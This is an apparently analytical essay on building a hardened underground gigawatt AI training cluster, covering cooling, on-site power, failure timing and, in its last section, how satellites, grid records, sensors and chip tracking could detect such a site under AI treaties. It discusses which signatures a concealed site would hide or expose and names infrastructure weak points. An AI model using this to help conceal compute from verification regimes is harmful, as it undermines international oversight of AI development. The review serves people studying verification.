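Heat flows by itself only from something hotter to something colder. Older data centers supplied cold water, so on warm days they needed chillers to move the heat into the hotter outside air. Coolant at 55 °C is hotter than the air almost anywhere on Earth, so a dry cooler, which is a large radiator with fans, can cool it without a chiller. Nvidia expects its reference design to need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year in some climates. But when the air in Abu Dhabi is above 40 °C, a radiator can hardly bring the coolant back down to 45 °C, so the UAE's planned mountain sites would probably need chillers or evaporation for much of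 the summer.

Warm coolant also reduces the number of radiators needed, because a radiator's output is roughly proportional to how much hotter the incoming liquid is than the incoming air. On a 25 °C day, liquid at 55 °C is 30 °C hotter than the air and liquid at 40 °C is 15 °C hotter, so the hotter circuit needs about half as many radiators. Leaving out the chillers saves power too. The U.S. Army estimates that refrigeration uses electricity equal to about 20% of the heat it removes, all of which becomes additional heat.

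Coolant at 45 to 55 °C may be even more useful in a seawater system, because water that enters at 9 °C could leave at 39 °C. With a rise of 30 °C instead of 10 °C, the intake drops from 24 to 8 cubic meters per second, and the tunnel diameter from 3.2 to 1.8 meters. Water that hot would harm fish near the outlet. The Clean Water Act regulates such discharges in the United States, as Epoch AI notes, but a government that expects air raids might accept the damage.

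The racks and most of the cooling system can be underground, including the pumps, the heat exchangers and the coolant distribution units, which transfer heat from the rack circuit to the building circuit without mixing the two liquids. The heat must finally pass to outside air or open water, so either the radiators stand outside or large flows of air or water must be brought in.

A small part of the site will still need cold air or chilled water. Batteries, for example, last longer at 24 °C or below, the temperature the Army manual recommends. The manual also suggests cooling transformers and generators with liquid where possible, which would keep this second cooling system small.

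### Towers, dry coolers and deep water

| Method | Flow for 1 GW | Exposed parts | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 20,000 m³/s of air, 0.4 m³/s of water | About 1,000 towers of 1 MW, plus the water supply | Easy to add towers, harder to duplicate the water supply |
| Dry coolers | 41,000 m³/s of air | Radiators and fans over several hectares | Easy to add |
| Fjord, deep lake or sea | 8 to 24 m³/s of water | A few intakes and outlets | Each large part needs a duplicate |

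Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* offers 1 MW cooling towers for sites of up to 1 GW, so a site of that size would need about a thousand. The towers are vulnerable to attack, but destroying 100 of them would remove only a tenth of the capacity, and on a cool day the rest might carry the whole load. The pipes are a greater worry. With any type of surface cooler, a circuit that warms by 10 °C must carry 24 cubic meters of liquid per second between the coolers and the mountain, and a broken main could drain it. Valves that isolate each group of coolers would limit the loss. The coolant in the racks would remain in place because the distribution units keep it separate.

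Cooling towers take up less ground than dry coolers, but they stop working without fresh water. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003, a reissue of a 1986 manual) treats rivers, ponds and shallow aquifers as vulnerable and tells designers to store enough water inside the site to last through an attack. For makeup water, it suggests hardened wells, preferably into two or more separate aquifers. Dry coolers don't need fresh water, so in a cool climate they look like the better choice for a site under threat, despite their size.

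The Corps also describes towers that can survive a nearby explosion, though not a direct hit. They are reinforced concrete cylinders, built on the surface or sunk below it. Before an attack, the crew stops the fans and switches to stored water. Afterwards, they flush dust out of the towers and filter out particles as small as 2 microns from the water, because dirt would clog the heat exchangers. Building a thousand of these towers would be a very large project in itself.

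A deep fjord or lake is the best heat sink where one exists. An attacker can't use it up or set it on fire, and the only exposed parts of the cooling system are underwater openings. Builders can dig the intake tunnel from inside the mountain and blast through the lake bed last, as Norwegian hydropower companies often do. The main weakness is that all the cooling water passes through a few openings. Seaweed and jellyfish have clogged the intakes of coastal nuclear plants, and rubble or a mine could also block these openings.

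For critical fans and pumps, the Corps recommends either two units that can each carry the full load or three that can each carry half. A site that needs 24 cubic meters of seawater per second could apply the second option by building three widely spaced intake tunnels, each about 2.3 meters in diameter. These would add very little to a million cubic meters of excavation. The site could also keep a field of dry coolers as a backup, since dry coolers and seawater cooling have almost no weaknesses in common.

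### Storing cold underground

The U.S. Army sorts hardened sites by how much blast pressure they must survive. During an attack, the weakest class can keep exchanging air with the outside. The intermediate class takes in air only for people and engines, and sends most of its heat into stored water. The strongest class closes completely. Before an attack, the two stronger classes use ordinary, unprotected cooling towers, which also keep the stored water cold.

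This works well for a command post. In one of the Corps's worked examples, an installation sheds 2 million British thermal units per hour, about 0.6 MW, into a reservoir for 10 days. The reference cluster gives off 1,700 times as much. At full power for one day, it would need these amounts of stored coolant:

| Coolant | Mass | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Water that warms by 30 °C | 690,000 tonnes | 690,000 m³ |
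| Water that warms from 10 °C to 50 °C | 520,000 tonnes | 520,000 m³ |
| Half ice, half water, from 0 °C to 30 °C | 295,000 tonnes | 310,000 m³ |
| Solid ice, from 0 °C to 30 °C | 190,000 tonnes | 205,000 m³ |

The first row follows from Q = m × c × ΔT, and the Army's rule for closed reservoirs gives about 720,000 cubic meters. Storing enough water for one day of cooling would add more than two thirds to the excavation. A week would take 4.8 million cubic meters, more than all the rock removed in the first phase at Jurong. Hot coolant helps a little because the stored water can get warmer before it stops being useful. Cheyenne Mountain's 17,000-cubic-meter heat-sink reservoir could absorb the cluster's heat for about 36 minutes at a rise of 30 °C.

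Ice absorbs more heat than cold water because melting 1 kg of it takes as much heat as warming 1 kg of water by 80 °C. In one U.S. Army Corps of Engineers calculation, a reservoir with about 40% ice lasted 62% longer than one that held only water at the freezing point. But ice is much harder to use. The Corps reports that crushed ice packs into a slush that won't spread along a reservoir, and recommends using small pieces and distributing them with a long screw conveyor. A solid block stores the most, but water has to flow around it evenly. Once the ice has melted, a refrigeration plant that removed 27 MW of heat would need a month to turn 190,000 tonnes of water at 10 °C back into ice.

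A smaller reservoir makes more sense. Absorbing an hour of heat at full power takes about 29,000 tonnes of water, which would fill 3% of the excavation. With that much stored, the site could close its valves during a raid, or keep running while crews isolate a broken pipe. The same water would last ten hours if the cluster ran at a tenth of its power.

Natural aquifers could hold far more cold than any tank. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory, is studying this kind of storage for large data centers. In winter or at night, coolers on the surface chill water and pumps inject it underground. On hot days the water comes back up, absorbs heat and returns to a separate hot well (*NLR Analysis Identifies Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage as a Solution*). *Computing Facilities Can Save Big and Keep Cool by Looking Underground* (Bersine, 2026) reports storage capacities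 of up to terawatt-hours. One terawatt-hour would cool the reference cluster for 42 days.

The laboratory has modeled the method as a way to save money in hot weather. At a 1 GW site in Virginia, it would cut the cost of electricity for cooling by 70%, or about $20 million a year. The laboratory and its partners are still working toward commercial-scale demonstrations. If the water warmed by 30 °C, the cluster would need 8 cubic meters per second, which might take 80 to 160 good wells to supply and the same number to return the water underground. Protecting all those pumps is a different problem from protecting a reservoir. The method also needs a suitable aquifer, which a mountain of solid granite doesn't have.

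### When cooling stops

The time until shutdown after a cooling failure depends on what has failed. If the pumps stop, coolant stops flowing at the chips and they overheat almost at once. If the pumps keep running but the outdoor coolers are lost, the water in the building warms gradually.

Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, tested the first case in 2017. They switched off both pumps on a rack of liquid-cooled servers and timed how long the processors ran before they throttled, meaning that they slowed themselves down to give off less heat. These are the times for the most powerful processors, rated at 160 watts:

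| Load | Coolant at 20 °C | Coolant at 45 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 34 seconds | 23 seconds |
| A quarter | 82 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Idle | 353 seconds | 305 seconds |

The load mattered much more than the coolant temperature. Before they throttled, the hot chips also drew 6 to 37% more power than usual, because chips leak more current when hot.

A Rubin GPU can draw 14 times as much power as those processors. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second. Vertiv sells backup power systems, so this is probably close to the worst case. As a rough check, 2,300 watts heats 1 kg of copper by about 6 °C per second, so a copper plate with 30 °C to spare would reach its limit in about five seconds. The chip then shuts down to protect itself, though Vertiv adds that nearby memory and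 power regulators may not have the same protection.

A generator can't start within a few seconds, so the pumps need batteries. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* describes how the pumps usually switch to battery power while the chillers wait for the generators. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) recommends spare pumps as well, and storage tanks on both the rack and building circuits. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, sites typically have one more distribution unit than they need. The spare unit covers a single breakdown, but not a bomb that wrecks several units at once.

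In the second case, the operator has only minutes before the water gets too hot. Suppose the building circuit and its tanks hold 10,000 cubic meters of water. At 1 GW, the water warms by 1.4 °C per minute. If the operator normally supplies the racks at 35 °C, the water reaches the limit of 45 °C after seven minutes. If the supply is already at 45 °C to save on radiators, there is no margin. An operator who expects attacks should therefore size the radiators to supply cooler water than the chips need, and treat the last 10 °C as a reserve.

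Throttling the chips makes the cooling reserve last longer. If the operator pauses the run and the cluster's power falls to a fifth, a seven-minute reserve lasts 35 minutes. Throttling also lets a damaged site keep training. With half the coolers gone, the cluster could run at half power. It would probably lose less than half its output, because chips usually do more work per watt at lower speeds. The operator would have to slow all the chips evenly, because in a training run the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Letting one street overheat while the others ran at full speed would waste most of the power.

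Training also tolerates a shutdown better than most computing. Uptime Institute's *Resiliency considerations with DLC* (2023) points out that no users are waiting on such batch work, so a thermal shutdown doesn't directly cost revenue. If the operator saves a checkpoint every half hour, a sudden stop loses at most half an hour of work, provided the chips cool down undamaged and the coolers outside survive.

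## Supplying power without the grid

The owner of a hardened gigawatt cluster has good reason to generate electricity on site, because most of the public grid stands in the open and much of it is far from the data center. But an on-site power plant needs fuel or water, which also has to come from outside.

### What the grid exposes

A line that brings 1 GW to a mountain hangs from hundreds of steel towers and is easy to cut, but crews can usually replace a few towers within days. Transformers are harder to replace. One that handles several hundred megawatts can weigh more than 200 tonnes, and buyers typically wait two to three years because manufacturers build them to order. In 2013, gunmen with rifles damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, and the utility needed 27 days to repair them. A missile would probably have done more severe damage.

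The owner could put the site's transformers underground and buy spares, but that wouldn't protect the substation at the other end of the line or the power plants that supply it. An attack could also make a new route necessary, and IFP, an American think tank, puts the average time for a new transmission line at 10 years.

A site with its own generators still needs transformers, but they can be much smaller. Large engines generate at roughly 11,000 to 14,000 volts. The site can distribute power at that voltage and step it down near the racks with transformers of a few megawatts each. Dozens of spares would fit in a side tunnel.

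The fuel supply, the openings for air and exhaust, and the heat-rejection equipment stay exposed. Outdoor generators are no safer than a substation, although a few hundred small ones are harder to destroy than four large transformers.

A site with its own power plant can still use the grid. It could buy electricity in peacetime and disconnect in a crisis, which engineers call islanding. American grid power is available about 99.93% of the time, or about six hours of outages a year, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). On-site plants need spare generators to match that reliability.

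### Gas and diesel

The table compares the main ways to generate 1 GW. The heat from generation is in addition to the 1 GW that the cluster gives off.

| Source | Efficiency | Daily supply | Extra heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, combined cycle | 60% | 4 million m³ of gas | 0.7 GW |
| Gas, engines or simple turbines | 40% | 6 million m³ of gas | 1.5 GW |
| Diesel engines | 40% | 5,000 tonnes of fuel | 1.5 GW |
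| Nuclear reactor | 33% | Almost none | 2 GW |
| Hydropower, 200 m drop | 90% | 49 million m³ of water | 0.1 GW |

A combined-cycle plant burns a third less gas because it uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. The gas figures assume 36 megajoules per cubic meter. Holbrook and colleagues report that a planned campus in Hubbard, Texas, has contracted for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines. That is 5.7 million cubic meters a day per gigawatt, which is similar to the calculated figures.

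Only a pipeline can practically deliver that much gas. The pipe needs to be only about half a meter wide and can be buried, but it may run for hundreds of kilometers and depend on compressor stations above ground.

Simple-cycle gas turbines generating 1 GW also take in about 2,000 cubic meters of air per second, only 5% of what dry coolers need. At 10 meters per second, this flow requires a duct with a cross-section of 200 square meters, roughly that of one street at Lefdal. The exhaust is harder to handle because it leaves at around 500 °C and has almost three times the volume of the intake air. It needs its own heat-resistant shafts, well away from the intakes.

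Diesel engines need similar openings but no pipeline. They would burn 5,000 tonnes of fuel a day, enough to fill about 170 road tankers of 30 tonnes each. But diesel keeps in ordinary tanks, so the owner can stockpile it for a siege. Many engines and turbines can burn either gas or liquid fuel, so a sensible design would run on pipeline gas in peacetime and switch to stored diesel if an attacker cut the pipe.

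The engines would fit underground without much trouble. Sixty engines of 18 MW each, including a few spares, might need 200 square meters apiece in a hall 12 meters high. That would add about 144,000 cubic meters to the million the cluster already requires. Removing their heat would be harder. Roughly half of the engines' waste heat leaves with the exhaust, and the other half, about 0.75 GW, goes into cooling water and the surrounding air. The underground cooling system would have to handle 1.75 GW instead of 1 GW.

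### What off-grid campuses show

Several AI companies already run large sites on their own generators because grid connections take too long. Their experience is therefore better evidence of how quickly on-site generation can supply power than of how well it protects a site.

The largest plant belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that the company started its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024, about four months after site work began, using gas generators on trailers. For Colossus 2, it bought a former power plant site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025. A year later, state regulators counted 69 temporary turbines there with a capacity of about 1,775 MW, Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The company added that capacity in about a year, while digging and fitting out the underground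 cluster would take two to three and a half years.

Permits have caused more trouble than installation. Mississippi let the temporary turbines run for up to a year without air permits, and the civil rights group NAACP sued. The Justice Department took xAI's side, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. In November the state's permit board upheld its approval of 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). The federal government would probably find a way to permit a power plant for an underground data center too, since it already treats one for a civilian chatbot as a security matter.

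Other sites are smaller or not yet running. Ten turbines at Abilene supply 360 MW, Thomas reports, and a Vantage data center in Virginia has 132 MW. The Virginia site has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Holbrook and colleagues write that OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, was about to start in September 2026 with more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 MW each. If one engine fails, the site loses only about 0.2% of its supply, which is useful for a plant that is expected to be damaged.

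Thomas counted 59 American projects with about 90 GW of planned generation in mid-2026, but only about 2 GW was running. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) puts the worldwide figures at 2 GW running and about 114 GW planned. Many of the planned projects will probably never be built.

One reason is that equipment is scarce. Holbrook and colleagues found that the big turbine makers had no free production slots until after 2030. One buyer paid 16% above the fixed price to take over another buyer's place in the queue, or 46% with all costs included. Developers have turned to ship engines, refurbished jet engines from Boeing 747s and turbines from Boom Supersonic, which had never sold a power plant. Transformers and switchgear are also scarce. The turbine shortage may ease. According to Latitude Media's *Is the gas turbine bottleneck solving itself?*,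 the bank Jefferies expects the supply of gas turbines and close substitutes to grow by over 80% by 2030. A government could also order manufacturers to serve it first.

Gas pipelines can take longer to get than generators. The pipeline for Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI campus in New Mexico, was due to open in August 2026 but still had no approved route then. Its builder now promises February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect gas to arrive in April or May.

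The most ambitious plan is in Box Elder County, Utah, where the investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build a campus called Wonder Valley, or the Stratos Project. Data Center Frontier's *Utah's Wonder Valley and the Industrialization of AI Infrastructure* put it at 7.5 to 9 GW, with 3 GW in the first phase, compared with an average demand of about 4 GW for the whole state. Roth's (2026) *New 'Wonder Valley' data center diagrams reveal 17% power reduction* reports that in June the developer cut the planned power by 17% and the area by about half. KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center* describes the October version, which has fifteen 500 MW gas-fired blocks, totaling 7.5 GW.

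The plan still looks unsettled. The application describes the blocks as combined-cycle plants in one place and reciprocating engines in another. The project had no named customer in spring and faced three lawsuits by October, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*.

Wonder Valley would also be a poor model for a hardened site. All its gas would come through the Ruby Pipeline, which is 680 miles (1,100 km) long and can carry about 42 million cubic meters a day. At the rate in the Hubbard contract, 7.5 GW of engines would burn about 43 million cubic meters a day. An attacker could shut down the whole campus by breaking the pipeline hundreds of kilometers away, unless the campus stored another fuel.

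### Load swings and batteries

Training is a difficult load for a small power plant. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls together. If the run crashes, demand can drop by hundreds of megawatts in less than a second.

A generator spins faster when demand drops and slower when it rises, which changes the frequency of the electricity. Until the controls react, the frequency changes at about this rate:

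rate = f × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × P)

Here f is the normal frequency (60 Hz in America), ΔP is the sudden change in demand and P is the capacity of the running generators. H is how long the energy stored in the spinning machinery could supply full power, usually a few seconds. With an H of 4 seconds, a 300 MW drop on a 1 GW island changes the frequency by more than 2 Hz per second. Generators typically disconnect to protect themselves when the frequency is a few hertz off, so the site could black out within a second or two. On a grid with 500 GW of generators running, the same drop would hardly be noticeable.

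Even small swings in load can damage turbines. At the first Colossus site, the load fluctuated by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Swings that fast can twist a turbine's shaft back and forth at its natural frequency and wear it out. xAI responded with 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries and had 324 MW by May 2025, Thomas reports.

A battery reacts within milliseconds. It charges when the chips pause and discharges when they resume, so the load on the generators stays nearly steady. The operator keeps it partly charged so that it can do either. A 500 MW swing that lasts one second involves only 139 kilowatt-hours, less than 4% of what one Megapack container holds. But each container delivers only about 1.9 MW of power, so a 500 MW swing needs about 260 of them.

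That matches current practice. One equipment supplier told investors that its data center clients install batteries with about half the power of their gas plants, according to Holbrook and colleagues. For the reference cluster, this would mean about 500 MW of batteries that store about 1,000 MWh. They couldn't run the whole cluster alone, but if half the generators failed, they could replace the lost power for two hours. In that time, the operator could save a checkpoint, start the spare engines and continue training.

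Lithium batteries are a hazard in a tunnel because they release toxic and flammable gas when they burn. In January 2025, a fire destroyed much of a large battery plant at Moss Landing, California. The battery containers should be outside or in separate tunnels with their own exhaust.

A site without large spinning machines may fail to isolate its own short circuits, because circuit breakers detect a fault by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines supply 5 to 10 times their normal current during a fault, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells are limited by their electronics to about 1.2 to 2 times. Synchronous condensers, which are large motors that spin without driving anything, can supply the missing current.

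### Hydropower and solar

Hydropower is the most attractive source for a buried cluster because the same water can cool it. The flow in cubic meters per second is:

Q = P ÷ (ρ × g × h × η)

P is the power in watts, ρ the density of water, g the acceleration of gravity (9.81), h the drop in meters and η the efficiency. With a 200-meter drop and 90% efficiency, generating 1 GW requires about 570 cubic meters of water per second. Cooling the cluster requires only 24 cubic meters per second, and if the cluster's heat went into the whole flow, the water would warm by 0.4 °C.

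Underground hydropower stations already have generators large enough to run the reference cluster. Each of the 16 inside the mountains at Baihetan produces 1 GW. But few underground stations could supply a gigawatt all year. The cluster would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, while Kvilldal, the most powerful station in Norway, generates only about 3.5 terawatt-hours in a typical year. Its capacity is 1,240 MW, but its reservoir doesn't collect enough water to run it constantly.

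The dam is the weak point. An explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine in June 2023 and emptied most of its reservoir within days. A plant fed by a natural mountain lake has no dam to breach, but it still depends on a clear intake, and a dry year can cut its supply.

Solar panels need no fuel or water either. Because they average a quarter of their rated output, the cluster would need about 4 GW of panels over some 80 square kilometers, and thousands of battery containers for the night. The panels would be exposed, but so spread out that a bomb would destroy only a tiny share of them. The only operating example Holbrook and colleagues mention is far smaller, a data center in Sparks, Nevada, with 12 MW of solar power, second-hand electric-car batteries and a grid connection for backup.

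### Reactors inside mountains

A nuclear reactor doesn't need daily fuel deliveries. One that generates 1 GW uses about 25 tonnes of fuel a year and can run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings. The drawback is that the reactor and the cluster would together shed 3 GW of heat. Removing it takes 72 cubic meters of river or sea water per second if the water warms by 10 °C, which requires an intake tunnel 5.5 meters in diameter.

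A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because its fuel keeps decaying. A reactor of this size gives off about 200 MW just after shutdown and around 15 MW a day later. Without cooling, its core can melt, so it needs protected backup cooling even if the owner is willing to switch off the computer cluster when the cluster's own cooling fails.

The largest underground reactors were at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, then a secret Soviet city called Krasnoyarsk-26. Three reactors made plutonium for weapons in tunnels under roughly 200 meters of rock beside the Yenisei River. The first started in 1958. Outside estimates put each at around 2 GW of heat. The first two contaminated the Yenisei by drawing its water through the reactor and releasing it back into the river. The third used a closed circuit and also supplied heat and electricity to the city. Two closed in 1992 and the last in 2010.

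Zheleznogorsk is probably the best evidence that engineers can remove a gigawatt of heat from inside a mountain. They did it there for decades, but they needed one of the world's largest rivers next to the site.

Chooz A, in the French Ardennes, was an ordinary power reactor in a hillside cavern, with its turbine outside the hill. It used water from the Meuse and generated about 300 MW from 1967 to 1991, less than a third of what the cluster needs. The operator, EDF, has been dismantling the reactor since then.

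Switzerland's underground reactor at Lucens was much smaller, producing 30 MW of heat and about 6 MW of electricity. In January 1969, within a year of entering service, part of its fuel melted. Moisture had corroded the metal around the fuel, and the debris blocked the flow of carbon dioxide coolant. The cavern contained most of the radioactivity, but the reactor never ran again. A similar accident at an underground cluster would be much worse, because contamination trapped by the rock could make the neighboring computer halls unusable.

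China never finished Project 816, its underground plutonium plant near Chongqing. More than 60,000 soldiers and workers dug from 1967 until 1984, when the government canceled the project with most of the construction done. According to Chinese accounts, the excavation totaled about 1.5 million cubic meters and the floor area 104,000 square meters, both close to the estimates for the reference cluster. Water from the Wu River would have cooled the reactor.

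### Small reactors and boreholes

Small modular reactors generate up to about 300 MW each, and their makers hope to build them largely in factories. Several would suit a cluster better than one large reactor, because each can shut down for refueling while the others run. But in June 2026 the United States had none in operation and the rest of the world had only a handful, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*.

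China's ACP100, on Hainan, should generate 125 MW, so the cluster would need eight. It passed a turbine test without nuclear fuel in December 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese SMR completes non-nuclear steam start up test* (2026). OKDIARIO's *China switched on a mini nuclear reactor only 14 meters tall* (2026) reported that international records still showed no chain reaction or grid connection as of May 20, 2026.

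American test reactors made quick progress in the summer of 2026, but they are tiny. Five reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, under federal authorization, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality*. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 did so on June 18 at practically zero power. A commercial version would generate 5 MW, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Valar Atomics becomes second company to have advanced unit reach criticality* (2026), so the cluster would need 200 of them.

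A large enough plant is further off. The developer Elementl plans up to 1.5 GW of small reactors in Ohio, and construction of the first could begin in 2030, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Valar's Ward 250 reaches criticality in Utah*. A state that started digging now could finish its caverns by then.

The California company Deep Fission wants to lower reactors into boreholes. World Nuclear News' *Three US states in line for Deep Fission's underground SMRs* describes a 15 MW reactor in a hole 30 inches (76 cm) wide and a mile (1.6 km) deep. A mile-high column of water exerts about 157 times atmospheric pressure at the bottom, close to what an ordinary pressurized water reactor needs to keep its water from boiling. The reactor heats a separate supply of water, and the steam rises to a turbine at the surface.

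At that depth, the reactor would be safe from any bomb, but its turbine would be as exposed as any other. The cluster would need 67 boreholes. Builders could perhaps put the turbines in a cavern at the top of the holes, but the turbines would still have to shed around 2 GW of heat.

The project is at an early stage. In March 2026, Deep Fission began drilling an 8-inch-wide test well, the first of three, in Parsons, Kansas (Deep Fission, 2026). In June, the company described its reactor as "unproven" in a share offering and had yet to drill a hole of commercial size (Chilson, 2026, *Company proposing nuclear power facility in Kansas plans stock offering*). A prototype canister arrived in July (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Deep Fission receives prototype reactor canister*). The company missed the government's July 4 target (Schnelle, 2026, *Mile-underground Kansas nuclear reactor didn't meet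 its July 4 goal*). By October it had passed a first regulatory milestone, but critics doubted that it had the money to finish (Schnelle, 2026, *Kansas underground nuclear reactor passes a hurdle*).

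## How visible the construction is

A state could hardly dig a cavern for a gigawatt of computers without its rivals noticing. Finding out what the cavern is for is harder and could take them years. The threat to sabotage a bunker during construction depends on rivals both noticing the work and learning that the bunker is a data center.

### What outsiders can observe at each stage

| Stage | Visible signs | What else could explain them |
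|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Land purchases, permits, new roads | Mine, military base |
| Digging | Portals, spoil heaps, trucks, blasting | Mine, hydropower station, missile base |
| Fitting out | Transformers, generators, coolers, pipelines | Power plant, large factory |
| Chip deliveries | Large orders, a few hundred truckloads | Data center on the surface |
| Operation | Hot air or warm water, noise, fuel deliveries | Power plant, smelter |

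The excavated rock is the most visible of these signs. If crews haul away the reference cavern's 100,000 truckloads around the clock for 13 months, a loaded truck will leave the portals every six minutes. Piled 10 meters high, the rock would cover at least 15 hectares, about 20 soccer fields. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels 10 meters wide, so the heap would fill about 1,500 pixels.

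Analysts can estimate the volume of the cavern by dividing the volume of the heap of excavated rock by 1.5, to allow for the gaps between the pieces. The result is a minimum, since builders often use some of the rock for roads and concrete.

Chip deliveries are nearly invisible next to the spoil traffic. At ten racks per truck, 8,300 racks take 830 truckloads, less than 1% of the number needed for spoil. The fuel supply is easier to spot. A cluster that ran on diesel would need about 170 tankers a day, and crews laying a gas pipeline clear a long strip of land.

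### How Epoch AI measures surface campuses

Outsiders can measure data centers on the surface quite well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds them through company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images. Staff sometimes find them by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta site in Ohio and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites. When a newspaper mentioned Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

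An AI data center differs from a warehouse or factory in having rows of cooling units with fans, rows of diesel generators and a substation. To estimate its power, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, ideally in images with pixels of 30 cm or less. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of products gives the capacity of each unit, and then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

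The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two large fans each could remove 210.5 MW of heat by the model's estimate. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. In theory, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, but where Epoch AI had another figure to check against, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Confusing one type of equipment with another causes bigger errors. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

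Air quality permits provide a second check because they list the number and capacity of the diesel generators, and the applications often include site plans. For Abilene, figures from six separate sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* points to cars parked at the entrances of a Meta campus and colored streaks over its cooling fans. The streaks appear because the fans turn while the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment.

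Even so, Epoch AI's database covered only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a likely range of 30 to 79%. Much of the rest is missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large, mostly American sites that opened in 2024 or later, not because it is hidden.

Burial would remove much of this evidence. There would be no roofs to count, the generators and transformers could be inside the mountain, and a military project might publish no permits. But if the cluster released its heat into the air, its thousand cooling towers or several hectares of radiators would still be outside, and the formula would work about as well as it does for a surface campus. A site cooled by a fjord would have no fans to count, so analysts would have to look for warm water instead.

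### Comparing the methods of detection

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare ways to find undeclared data centers when checking states' compliance with AI treaties. They consider satellite images reliable for sites above about 10 MW, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. The evidence for that threshold is thin because it comes from one image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones.

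The paper does not rule out that an owner could hide a site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though it considers the upper end difficult. Judging by Epoch AI's figure for Abilene, the reference cluster would have the equivalent of about a million, roughly ten times the largest site the paper considers.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellites only as a supplement to other methods, because a determined state could get around them. Radar satellites work at night and through clouds, so they could track a growing spoil heap in any weather, but their signal can't reach a cavern under tens of meters of rock.

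In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues call infrared satellites "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because so much heat is difficult to mask. But they also list underground construction as a weakness of satellite monitoring.

An infrared camera could detect the coolers of a hall 80 meters underground but not the hall, because heat moves through rock so slowly that the ground above would take decades to warm noticeably. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 meters that shows the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin-mining data center in Texas.

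A gigawatt would also stand out in the records of most electricity grids. The largest American bitcoin mines use up to 500 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But they point out that grid analysis requires the utility's cooperation, and that a site with its own generators doesn't appear in the records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of generation for a training run spread over several sites, though not easily. A single gigawatt plant would be much harder to hide.

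Seismic and acoustic sensors pick up vibrations from machinery. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them especially useful at underground sites, but the sensors have to be close by, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such sensors can distinguish a data center from other underground construction. They seem to be right about the digging phase, because drilling and blasting sound much the same whatever the hall is for. Once the data center is operating, thousands of pumps and fans running day and night should be easier to recognize.

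Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips and a training run could be split among many small sites that are easy to overlook. They concede that searching may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, and the reference cluster has up to ten times that many.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. The reference cluster's half a million GPUs would be a large part of that remainder, so someone would probably notice the purchase. But knowing who bought the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Wasil and colleagues also note that customs records are less useful against a country that makes its own chips.

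Baker and colleagues put more weight on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, not counting the crews who built the data centers. Building underground would probably increase the number of people who know about a project and might talk. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable human sources are, because that depends on the number of insiders and their loyalty.

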